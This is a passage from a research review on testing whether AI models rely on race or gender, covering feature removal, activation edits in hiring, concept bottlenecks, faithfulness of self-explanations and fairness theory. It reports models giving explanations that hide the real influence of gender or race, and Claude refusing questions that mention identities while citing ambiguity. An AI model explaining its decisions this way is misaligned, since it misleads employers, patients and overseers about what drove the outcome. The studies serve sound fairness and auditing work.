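| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9 billion | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five racial differences were statistically significant, so race affected the models' scores. In the pain task, the smaller model was more likely to treat Black patients and the larger one was less likely to. But removing the race features changed the scores by less than 3%, and removing them from five layers at once hardly helped.

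The percentages in the last column describe the whole score, which depends mostly on the patient's medical details. The effect on the racial difference itself was somewhat larger in two tasks. The difference fell by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of its original size, and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, about a sixth. It didn't change in the other three tasks. Simply instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected and made the model much more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

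Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when the task is simple, but spread out and entangled with medical concepts when the model reads a full record. If so, removing race would also remove medical information. A tester would have to work out whether each medical feature was standing in for race, which labelled features are supposed to make unnecessary.

Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it. They chose features by their descriptions, so they could have missed one that encodes race but has a medical description. An autoencoder also rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and some information about race may be in the part it leaves out. In either case, if removing a model's labelled race features changes nothing, a hospital shouldn't conclude that the model ignores race. The models in these tasks demonstrably responded to race, and this test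 would have missed most of that response.

### Race and gender directions in hiring

Removing race and gender worked much better in a hiring experiment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which applicants to interview, using real CVs with changed names. With short prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps in interview rates reached 12%, even with the warnings still included. The gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

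The researchers then edited the activations of the open models, including Gemma 2 27B and Mistral 24B. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction for race, and did the same for gender. Setting the activations to zero along these directions had badly damaged some models, so they used the midpoint between the groups instead. For example, if texts about Black applicants average 4 along the race direction and texts about White applicants average 2, the edit sets the value for every text to 3, because zero would be far from the model's normal activations.

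This edit typically reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3 models.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from short scenarios that another language model had written about decisions such as hiring and credit. The directions still worked on real CVs with long prompts, including when the only sign of race was a college. For the college test, the researchers took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Removing the race direction reduced the gap between the two groups of CVs, which is evidence that the models had been responding partly to race and not only to the colleges'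 prestige.

Earlier work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan reduced bias by about half by removing a set of race directions from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but the directions worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Nguyen and Tan found the directions by searching for the part of the activations that controls the output, so the result may have depended on the prompts they searched with. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios and used larger models. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which made the difference.

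An employer should therefore check a direction on its own prompts before using it to test for reliance or reduce bias. Whether a direction works also depends on the kind of signal. Schröder and colleagues found that race vectors trained on mentions of racial groups failed almost completely on dialect. Karvonen and Marks tested names and colleges, which are closer to explicit labels than dialect is.

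The hiring and hospital results also suggest different remedies. An instruction to ignore race often worked in the hospital tasks and failed in hiring, while editing the activations had the opposite results. This could be because race is easier to separate from a person's qualifications than from their medical history. But the task may not explain the contrast, because Karvonen and Marks also edited every layer of much larger models and used average differences instead of labelled features.

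### Models that predict only through named concepts

All of these methods search for concepts in models that weren't designed to contain them, whereas a *concept bottleneck model* is built around a list of named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie". Its first part scores an input on each concept, and its second part predicts the answer from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. If no concept on the list concerns gender, it seems the model shouldn't be able to use gender.

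Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, found that it still can. They trained models to recognise 200 activities, such as frying and pedaling, in 20,792 photographs of people. A language model proposed the concepts, mostly objects or places. The researchers measured *bias amplification*, or how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activity than from the true activity, after allowing for the model's ordinary mistakes.

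The concept bottleneck model amplified bias by 8.19%, compared with 8.68% for an ordinary network, so routing every prediction through named concepts removed very little of the gender information.

The researchers explain this by *leakage*: the concept scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. Because the scores are decimals rather than yes-or-no answers, the score for an object unrelated to gender can be slightly higher in photographs of men. When Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict gender instead of activities, the most useful concepts for identifying men included "clay" and "a mat" as well as "a necktie". Hundreds of such scores together can reveal a lot about gender, even though each one reveals little.

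The small scores also affected the predictions. For one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the correct answer. The largest contributors were sensible concepts such as stove, kitchen and oven. But the smallest 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight, and when the researchers kept only the top 25, the model answered "cooking" instead. An explanation listing only the top concepts would have left out part of what determined the answer.

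The researchers had the language model pick out the 46 concepts most associated with gender and retrained the model without them, but bias did not fall. They suspect that the retrained model had learned to infer gender from the remaining concepts. Setting the 46 concepts to zero in the trained model, without retraining, lowered bias amplification by only 0.3 percentage points.

The best result came from keeping only the strongest concept scores for each image and training the model against a second network, which was trained to infer gender from the model's predictions. This lowered bias amplification to 6.29%. Accuracy was 42.69%, compared with 44.10% for the ordinary network. An employer who buys a CV screener built this way, with no mention of gender in its concept list, should still swap the names and titles on CVs and compare the scores.

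## Checking whether the model's own explanation admits the attribute

Anyone who uses a language model to screen CVs can ask it why it preferred one applicant, and it will usually give a sensible answer. But the model generates this explanation in the same way as any other text, so the reasons in it may not be what influenced the decision.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model long since replaced, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 answers. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the choice had depended on age and skills, the model should still have preferred the 26-year-old. Instead, it chose the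 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

Most of the explanations cited the candidates' skills and age, and none cited gender. One said the younger candidate might have more energy for the job. After the swap, another said the older candidate probably had more experience. Either explanation would look reasonable to an employer who saw only one version of the question.

Matton and colleagues wrote this question to provoke a misleading explanation, so it shows that such explanations occur but not how often. They modelled it on *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), one of the first studies of the problem. In that study, Miles Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype and added weak evidence about each person. Some of the models' explanations cited this evidence, which was an acceptable reason to give, and left out the stereotype that had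 influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues also found explanations that left out other influences, such as an answer the user had suggested.

### Comparing what a model cites with what changes its answers

To measure the problem, Matton and colleagues compute two numbers for every concept in a question. The first is its *causal effect*, which is how much the model's answers shift when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. A second language model lists the concepts and writes the edited questions, either replacing a concept's value or removing it. The researchers then compare the answers before and after with a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For gender in the nurse question, it is:

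0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 0.42

It would be zero if the swap had made no difference. When there are several possible edits, the causal effect is their average.

The second number, the *explanation-implied effect*, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. It is zero for gender in the nurse question.

The *faithfulness score* for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across all its concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most, and negative if they mostly cite the ones that matter least.

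The table gives the numbers for one question. Almost everyone has left a party, but a man is still there talking softly, and a woman is walking around the room. The model has to say who was acting calmly and reasonably, or that there is not enough information.

| Concept | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: causal effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
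| What the two people were doing | 0.19 | 100% | 0.11 | 100% |
| The time relative to the party | 0.40 | 0% | 0.02 | 2% |
| The setting | 0.15 | 0% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Their genders | 0.63 | 0% | 0.07 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | −0.33 | | 0.81 | |

GPT-3.5 gets a high score because it always cited the concept that had the largest effect on its answers. Gender had the second-largest effect, but the model never cited it, even though it chose the woman more often than the man regardless of who was talking softly. A tester concerned about gender should therefore check the gender row as well as the overall score.

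The plain correlation of Claude's four pairs of numbers is −0.46. The figure of −0.33 comes from a *hierarchical model*, which estimates all the questions together because four concepts and 50 answers per version are too few for a reliable result.

It does this in two stages. First, it assumes that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If identity has little effect in the other questions, it treats a large effect in this one as partly due to chance and reduces the estimate. Second, it assumes that the scores for individual questions are scattered around a common average, which is the score for the whole set, and pulls each one towards that average.

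Race came up in only 6 of the 30 questions, so Matton and colleagues pooled it with gender, wealth and disability in one "identity" category. If a model reacted to wealth but not to race, pooling would pull the estimates of their effects closer together. A tester interested in race alone would need enough questions about race to estimate its effect separately.

### What the older models left out

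The scores below are for 30 questions from a test of social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
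| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to say which model was most faithful, and newer models have replaced all three. The results are still useful for the kinds of omission they reveal.

Five of the social-bias questions had a clear answer in the text, and on these all three models used and cited the evidence, scoring 0.95. The misleading explanations came mainly from questions where the evidence was thin, as it is when an employer compares two similar candidates. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes didn't help. GPT-3.5's score fell to 0.61, partly because it more often declined to choose but still cited what the people had been doing.

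Matton and colleagues also found a kind of omission that earlier work had not reported. When they removed the genders from the party question, Claude chose the person talking softly 84% of the time. With the genders included, it chose this person 26% of the time and mostly answered that there was not enough information. Its explanations cited the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without the genders. The researchers think safety training caused this change by teaching models to refuse questions that might be prejudiced. When they made the softly spoken person a woman, Claude chose her 5% of the time. Its explanations mentioned neither the effect of including genders nor the effect of the person's particular gender.

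GPT-4o did something similar with race. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o named the person asking about prices in 8% of answers, compared with 95% when the question didn't mention race or gender. When the person asking about prices was a Black man, the rate more than tripled from the original 8%. GPT-4o's explanations never cited race or gender. But the model that wrote the edited questions had mistakenly changed race and gender together, so the effect can't be attributed to race alone.

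Claude made the opposite error on this question. In 54% of its explanations, it gave the people's identities as a reason for not answering, but it refused just as often when the identities were missing.

On the medical questions, demographic details had little effect and the GPT models rarely cited them, so their explanations were mostly accurate in leaving out race or sex. The low scores came from clinical details. For one patient, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than anything else did, but Claude never cited it and instead always cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

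### Searching for influences that models don't mention

Matton and colleagues measured every concept in a small number of questions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) instead searches thousands of applications for attributes that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons.

1. They show 30 applications to a language model and ask which attributes might affect the decision.
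2. For each attribute, they write two versions of every application, for example with "He" and "She". Another model rejects attributes whose versions differ in other ways.
3. They run the model under test and read its reasoning. If it often gives the attribute as a reason, they drop the attribute. The limit is 30%, both for ordinary applications and for pairs in which the decision flips.
4. They apply McNemar's test to the flips that remain, with a correction for the number of attributes.

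The tests covered seven models and used 1,336 CVs, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Every significant gender effect favoured women, and every significant effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The table gives the differences in acceptance rates in percentage points.

| Task | Unstated effect favouring women | Unstated effect favouring minority applicants |
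|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2.8 to 5.1 points in Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 to 5.1 points in Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Loans | 1.5 to 2.8 points in Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 points in QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Admissions | 2.6 to 6.0 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B | 2.6 to 5.8 points in Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 |

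The hiring results point in the same direction as those of Karvonen and Marks, whose CVs the researchers reused.

One pair of loan applications shows how a model can reach opposite decisions without citing race. Both came from a janitor named Andre Thompson with an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing an implausible income for a janitor and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing a strong income. A single flip could be chance, since the models' answers vary from run to run. But over 1,490 pairs, Claude approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often. It gave ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the responses where the decision flipped.

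It is harder to say which effects the models stated openly. The paper's tables mark many attributes as significant but stated, including race in loan decisions for both Gemma models, Gemini and Grok. But the procedure drops many attributes before testing whether they affect decisions, because the model mentions them. The mark therefore shows that a model discussed race but doesn't establish that race affected its decisions.

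Grok 4.1 Fast's responses discussed race and gender most. They mentioned one race-related attribute 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, they sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because the background "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, they mentioned the background but called it irrelevant. The procedure counts both kinds of response as openly mentioning the attribute, so a model influenced by race would pass as transparent even if its explanations falsely called race irrelevant.

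Arcuschin and colleagues checked the procedure by instructing a model to be biased. The procedure found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all those it was told to state. They also compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with an ordinary model from the same family. On loans, the two had the same number of unstated biases. This is only one pair of models, but it gives no reason to expect that models that reason at length will state more of their biases.

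In the experiment described in the previous section, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened a race feature inside two general-purpose Gemma 2 models while the models read hospital notes. This tests explanations in a different way, because the researchers knew what they had changed. They searched the models' reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. Race appeared only in a separate field that the prompt required. In one case, the altered model filled in this field with "African American", judged that the patient might become belligerent, and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons.

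This omission is striking, but the feature was not purely about race, so race may have been only part of what the explanation should have included.

### Newer models

Newer results are somewhat more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked other language models to make this prediction, first without the explanation and then with it, and calculated the share of errors that the explanation removed. For example, if accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the error rate would fall from 20% to 14%, so the explanation would have removed 30% of the errors.

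The actual figures were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests its own explanations contain some information about how it decides. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, the models' explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second person differed in sex or race, even though developers train models not to appear biased, which could make explanations less candid about these attributes. Explanations were more likely to mislead when the person differed in education or occupation. These results are averages and could miss rare cases in which sex decides the answer.

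They found such a case in a moral dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

Developers may be able to train models to give better explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that adds a factor to the input and rewards the model for citing that factor if and only if it changed the decision. A tester should check a model trained this way on attributes the developer didn't use in training.

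*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the usual tests don't suit a model's own explanations well, because the model can give different answers and reasons for the same input, and asking for reasons may change its decision. A tester can reduce both problems by collecting many explanations for each input and using the same prompt as the employer or hospital.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) deleted the clinical concepts that six models had cited on 150 exam questions. Only 23.3% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers conclude that most of the cited concepts did not drive the answers, but a concept can influence an answer even if deleting it changes nothing. If a fever and a blood test point to the same disease, deleting either one may not change the answer. Similarly, removing an applicant's name may not change a decision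 if a language on the CV still signals race.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the same researchers (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) report that 20.3% of answers changed when they added phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to exam questions. But in the other study, rewording the questions without adding race or sex changed about 22% of the same six models' answers on average. Some of the added phrases also made no sense, such as one that described a 45-year-old patient in a case about a newborn. The 20.3% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models relied on race or sex.

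### What a mention or an omission tells the tester

Suppose that race changes a model's decision for 400 of 10,000 applicants, and that the model's explanation cites race in 10% of those cases and 1% of the others. At these hypothetical rates, a tester should treat explanations that cite race very differently from those that don't.

| | Race changed the decision | Race did not change it | Total |
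|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation cites race | 40 | 96 | 136 |
| Explanation does not cite race | 360 | 9,504 | 9,864 |

If an explanation cites race, the chance that race changed the decision rises from 4% to 29%. That is a good reason to investigate, though most of these explanations would still be wrong. If an explanation doesn't cite race, the chance falls only to 3.6%, so the tester learns almost nothing from the omission.

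When an explanation mentions the attribute, the tester should therefore change the attribute and rerun the case several times. If the decision changes more often than it does between identical runs, this supports the explanation. If it doesn't, the model may have cited race without using it, as Claude did in the drug question, or other clues in the text may still signal race. A mention can also show that the model has connected a name with race, which a tester who swaps names would otherwise have to check separately. Grok, for example, guessed from the name Shanice that an applicant probably belonged to a minority.

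If the explanation doesn't mention race, or says that race was irrelevant, the tester should run the same test and rely on its result. This applies even if the rest of the explanation is correct because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

### Whether some groups get worse explanations

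A model may explain its decision less well to some people even if it makes the same decision for everyone. A rejected applicant who gets a single vague sentence instead of a detailed explanation doesn't know what to improve.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The prompt stated the decision, and the models only had to explain it. They did this once for each of two people who differed in a demographic detail. All eight measures of the explanations, including length, tone and reading level, differed significantly within pairs. But the analysis didn't account for which explanation scored higher, so any change in wording counted as a disparity. Swapping one White man's name for another might have produced a similar result, but the study didn't test this.

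The results that take direction into account are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave slightly more separate reasons. Muslim applicants received fewer reasons than Christian applicants, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. None of the five measures differed significantly between racial minorities and White people. Veldanda made 25 of these comparisons, so one or two would probably be significant by chance.

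Keita and colleagues had models write a short recommendation for each applicant in a set of matched CVs. The models used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness for the female versions. Most of this difference came from descriptive words that the researchers had put into the CVs. When they changed only the name, title and pronouns, the adjectives rarely differed significantly.

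A tester who removes copied words before comparing explanations has to remove the same words from both. In this experiment, only the male CVs contained the added word "strong". If the tester deleted it only from the men's recommendations, an unbiased model would appear to describe women as stronger. Keita and colleagues checked their method by replacing each woman's recommendation with a copy of the man's, and the measured difference was zero, as it should be.

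They also requested the recommendation separately from the salary estimate, so the recommendation can't show why a model suggested a lower salary for a woman. To test a model's explanation of a decision, a tester needs to get the decision and the explanation in the same response.

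## What a finding of reliance says about fairness

Knowing whether a model's output depends on race or gender is not enough to tell whether the model treats groups fairly. A model can rely on race and produce no gap between groups, and it can produce a large gap without relying on race.

### A score that never sees race

Suppose a health insurer runs a programme in which nurses give extra help to people with chronic illnesses. It covers 1,000 people in each of two racial groups, A and B, and 200 people in each group are ill. People in Group B spend half as much on care as equally ill people in Group A, perhaps because they live further from a clinic or can't take time off work.

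| Illness | People in each group | Yearly spending in Group A | Yearly spending in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Moderate | 70 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Mild | 40 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| None | 800 | $1,000 | $500 |

The insurer offers the programme to everyone who spent more than $5,000. That includes 160 of the 200 ill people in Group A but only 90 of the 200 in Group B, so the true positive rates are 80% and 45%.

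The rule would pass a test for reliance on race because it uses only the amount spent. Changing the race on someone's record never changes the decision, so the direct effect of race is zero. Race still has a total effect on the decision if being in Group B lowers a person's spending.

Now suppose the insurer doubles the recorded spending of everyone in Group B before applying the rule. The rule then selects 160 ill people in each group, which closes the gap. But it now relies heavily on race. Changing the recorded race would take places from 70 moderately ill people in Group B and give places to 40 mildly ill people in Group A.

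Someone in Group A who spent $4,000 and was turned down could complain that a person in Group B with the same spending got in. The insurer would answer that the person in Group B is sicker, but that answer is good only if the insurer is right about how spending relates to illness in each group. The old kidney formula also adjusted a measurement by race, and it delayed care for Black patients.

The correction can also leave one group with fewer places. If the programme has only 250 places and the insurer gives 125 to each group, Group A gets 35 fewer than before.

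### The care-management score

Something close to this happened in American hospitals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for a programme of extra help. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The score uses insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but its developer deliberately left out race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

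The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

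To estimate how many patients this affected, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Counting chronic conditions, as the simulation does, is a crude measure of need, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

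The cause was that the developer had trained the score to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care. As long as this difference in cost exists, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

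Obermeyer and colleagues didn't test whether the model behind the score inferred race from the claims. The model must have used something besides diagnoses, most likely past costs, to predict Black patients' lower spending, because predictions from diagnoses alone would have been too high for them. But even if a test had found some trace of race, it would not have identified the main mistake, which was using cost to measure need.

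The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
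| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, although none of the models used race. But the top group also accounted for less of the total cost, which matters to an insurer whose main aim is to save money.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept race out of the inputs throughout.

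Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. A hospital therefore can't rely on doctors' final decisions to correct the bias.

### Fairness in the process

People disagree about what such a case shows because they disagree about what fairness is. On one view, a decision is fair if the decision-maker reached it in a fair way. A finding that race changed the decision is then direct evidence of unfairness, unless the tester's written statement allowed that use of race.

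The best argument for this view concerns individuals. A woman who loses a job because of her gender has a complaint even if the employer hires as many women as men. Her complaint stands even if another woman got a different job because of her gender. Error rates for whole groups can't reveal this kind of wrong, because opposite effects cancel out.

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, extend the idea to the other features a model uses. They call a classifier unfair if it ignores a feature or relies on it too much for some groups compared with others. They tested a classifier of toxic comments whose developers had already tried to even out its results for comments about different groups. They used concept scores to measure how sensitive it was to adjectives in short sentences such as "They are terrible." For the label "toxicity", very negative adjectives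 scored 0.87, and neutral and positive ones scored 0. But when the researchers replaced "They" with the name of a group, the classifier became sensitive to neutral adjectives for some labels, and sometimes even to positive ones.

Their vectors represented the whole sentence, so these scores may reflect the group's name more than the adjective. The researchers also conclude that the names outweighed the sentiment. Either way, a kind comment about a group could look more toxic to the model because it names the group. The developers had attended to outcomes, but this problem remained.

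Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) turn the process view into a single number in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*. They calculate how fast a model's outputs change when its inputs change slightly, then average the results with most or all of the weight on words that carry information about gender. A lower number is supposed to mean a fairer model. They also asked people whether particular predictions seemed biased, for example when a model labels someone who "worked in a hospital" a nurse because the text says "she". Their measure matched these judgements better than an existing measure based on counterfactual inputs did. This suggests that many people think of fairness partly in terms of process. But the participants judged one prediction at a time, so they could not notice a gap between groups.

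The insurer's spending rule shows what this view can miss. If race were one of the recorded inputs and all the weight were on it, the rule would get a perfect score of zero. Krishna and colleagues say they have connected their measure to *statistical parity*, which usually means that a model selects the same share of each group. But the condition in their proof is only that the output stays the same when the attribute changes and the other inputs don't. The spending rule meets that condition but selects 160 people from one group and 90 from the other.

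They also describe a version that uses a second model to find inputs that predict the attribute. This could detect spending as a proxy for race, but it could also flag a legitimate symptom that is more common in one group.

A defender of the process view can reply that choosing spending as the target was part of the process, and that the insurer chose badly. This reply would be hard to dispute in the care-management case.

 

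That reply is good, but it widens "the process" to include choices that people made before the model existed. A test of whether the model relies on race can't cover those choices, so even on the process view, passing the test isn't enough to show fairness.

### Fairness in the outcome

On the other view, fairness depends on what happens to people. The spending rule leaves 110 ill people in Group B without help, and ignoring their race does not make them better off. A model may need to use race to find them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite earlier research showing that keeping a sensitive attribute out of a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair outcomes. They also cite real cases in which including it left Black people or women better off.

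On this view, a finding of reliance is only a clue to what might be causing a gap. It is also a poor guide to the size of the gap, as *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* shows. The researchers trained five versions of a classifier of doctors and nurses, varying the proportions of men and women in each job. For each version, they compared the gap in accuracy between groups with the difference between the concept scores for "man" and "woman".

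| Men among doctors in the training data (and women among nurses) | Accuracy gap, in points | Difference in concept scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 34.5 |

The concept scores distinguish the balanced version from the others. But a difference of 37.5 went with a gap of 3.7 points, while a smaller difference of 34.5 went with a gap of 25.9 points.

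The outcome view also has a difficulty, because outcomes can be made equal without helping anyone. The insurer could close its gap by dropping 70 of the 160 ill people it found in Group A, leaving 90 in each group. Supporters can answer that a tester should count the people the model harms as well as compare the groups.

People who judge fairness by outcomes also have to decide which outcome to measure. The care-management score treated Black and White patients almost equally when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness. Choosing between those measures requires a moral argument about what the programme is for, just as judging fairness by process requires one about which uses of race are acceptable.

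The two views rarely conflict over matched CVs. If changing "Ms." to "Mr." gets an applicant an interview, the process was unfair and she also missed out on an interview because of it. The views conflict more often when groups differ in ways that matter to the decision, as in medicine. For a programme meant to find ill people, the outcome should usually count for more, because a rule that misses over half of the ill people in one group fails at its purpose whatever information it uses.

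### What people do when an explanation shows gender

Many organisations expect explanations to help with both kinds of fairness. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also mentioned fairness. The hope is that someone who sees "gender" in an explanation will recognise a biased prediction and correct it. Schoeffer and colleagues say that many such claims lack nuance and that no reliable evidence shows existing methods deliver the promised benefits, citing a critical survey by Deck and colleagues.

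They tested the hope in their own experiment, asking 600 people to decide from short biographies whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six errors followed a stereotype, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

One group of participants saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words that indicated gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models that used different words but made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

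Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair than those who saw job-related words highlighted, and they overrode it more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, puts the increase at 4.5 percentage points. But participants overrode correct recommendations as readily as incorrect ones, and their accuracy didn't improve.

Even so, the gap in error rates between men and women became smaller. An example with the same 14 biographies shows how this can happen. The AI wrongly labels three of the four women professors as teachers, but none of the three men. Suppose a participant distrusts the AI and changes two women's labels from "teacher" to "professor". One of these women is a professor and the other is a teacher.

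| | AI alone | After the two overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Women professors labelled teachers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors labelled teachers | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Women teachers labelled professors | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Men teachers labelled professors | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The gap shrinks from 75 points to 50 for professors and from 75 to 42 for teachers, although the participant is no better at spotting errors. One woman benefits, but another is now misclassified. This is an improvement to someone who cares only about the gap, but not to someone who wants each person judged correctly.

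Highlighting job-related words had the opposite effect. Participants tended to follow the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap in error rates grew. The explanations were accurate, because that model did use those words, but the words looked relevant and so made biased recommendations easier to accept. An employer could get the same result from an accurate explanation that lists only sensible reasons.

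In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations that revealed the model's use of gender made participants' predictions less favorable to women. The 350 participants predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women. When the explanation showed that the model had counted gender against women, participants were 33 percentage points more likely to cite unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. Yet the share of women they predicted would repay on time fell by 13 points, while their predictions for men didn't change significantly.

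When the bias worked through the applicant's college instead, predictions that women would repay fell by 7 points. Some participants found reasons to agree with the model. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

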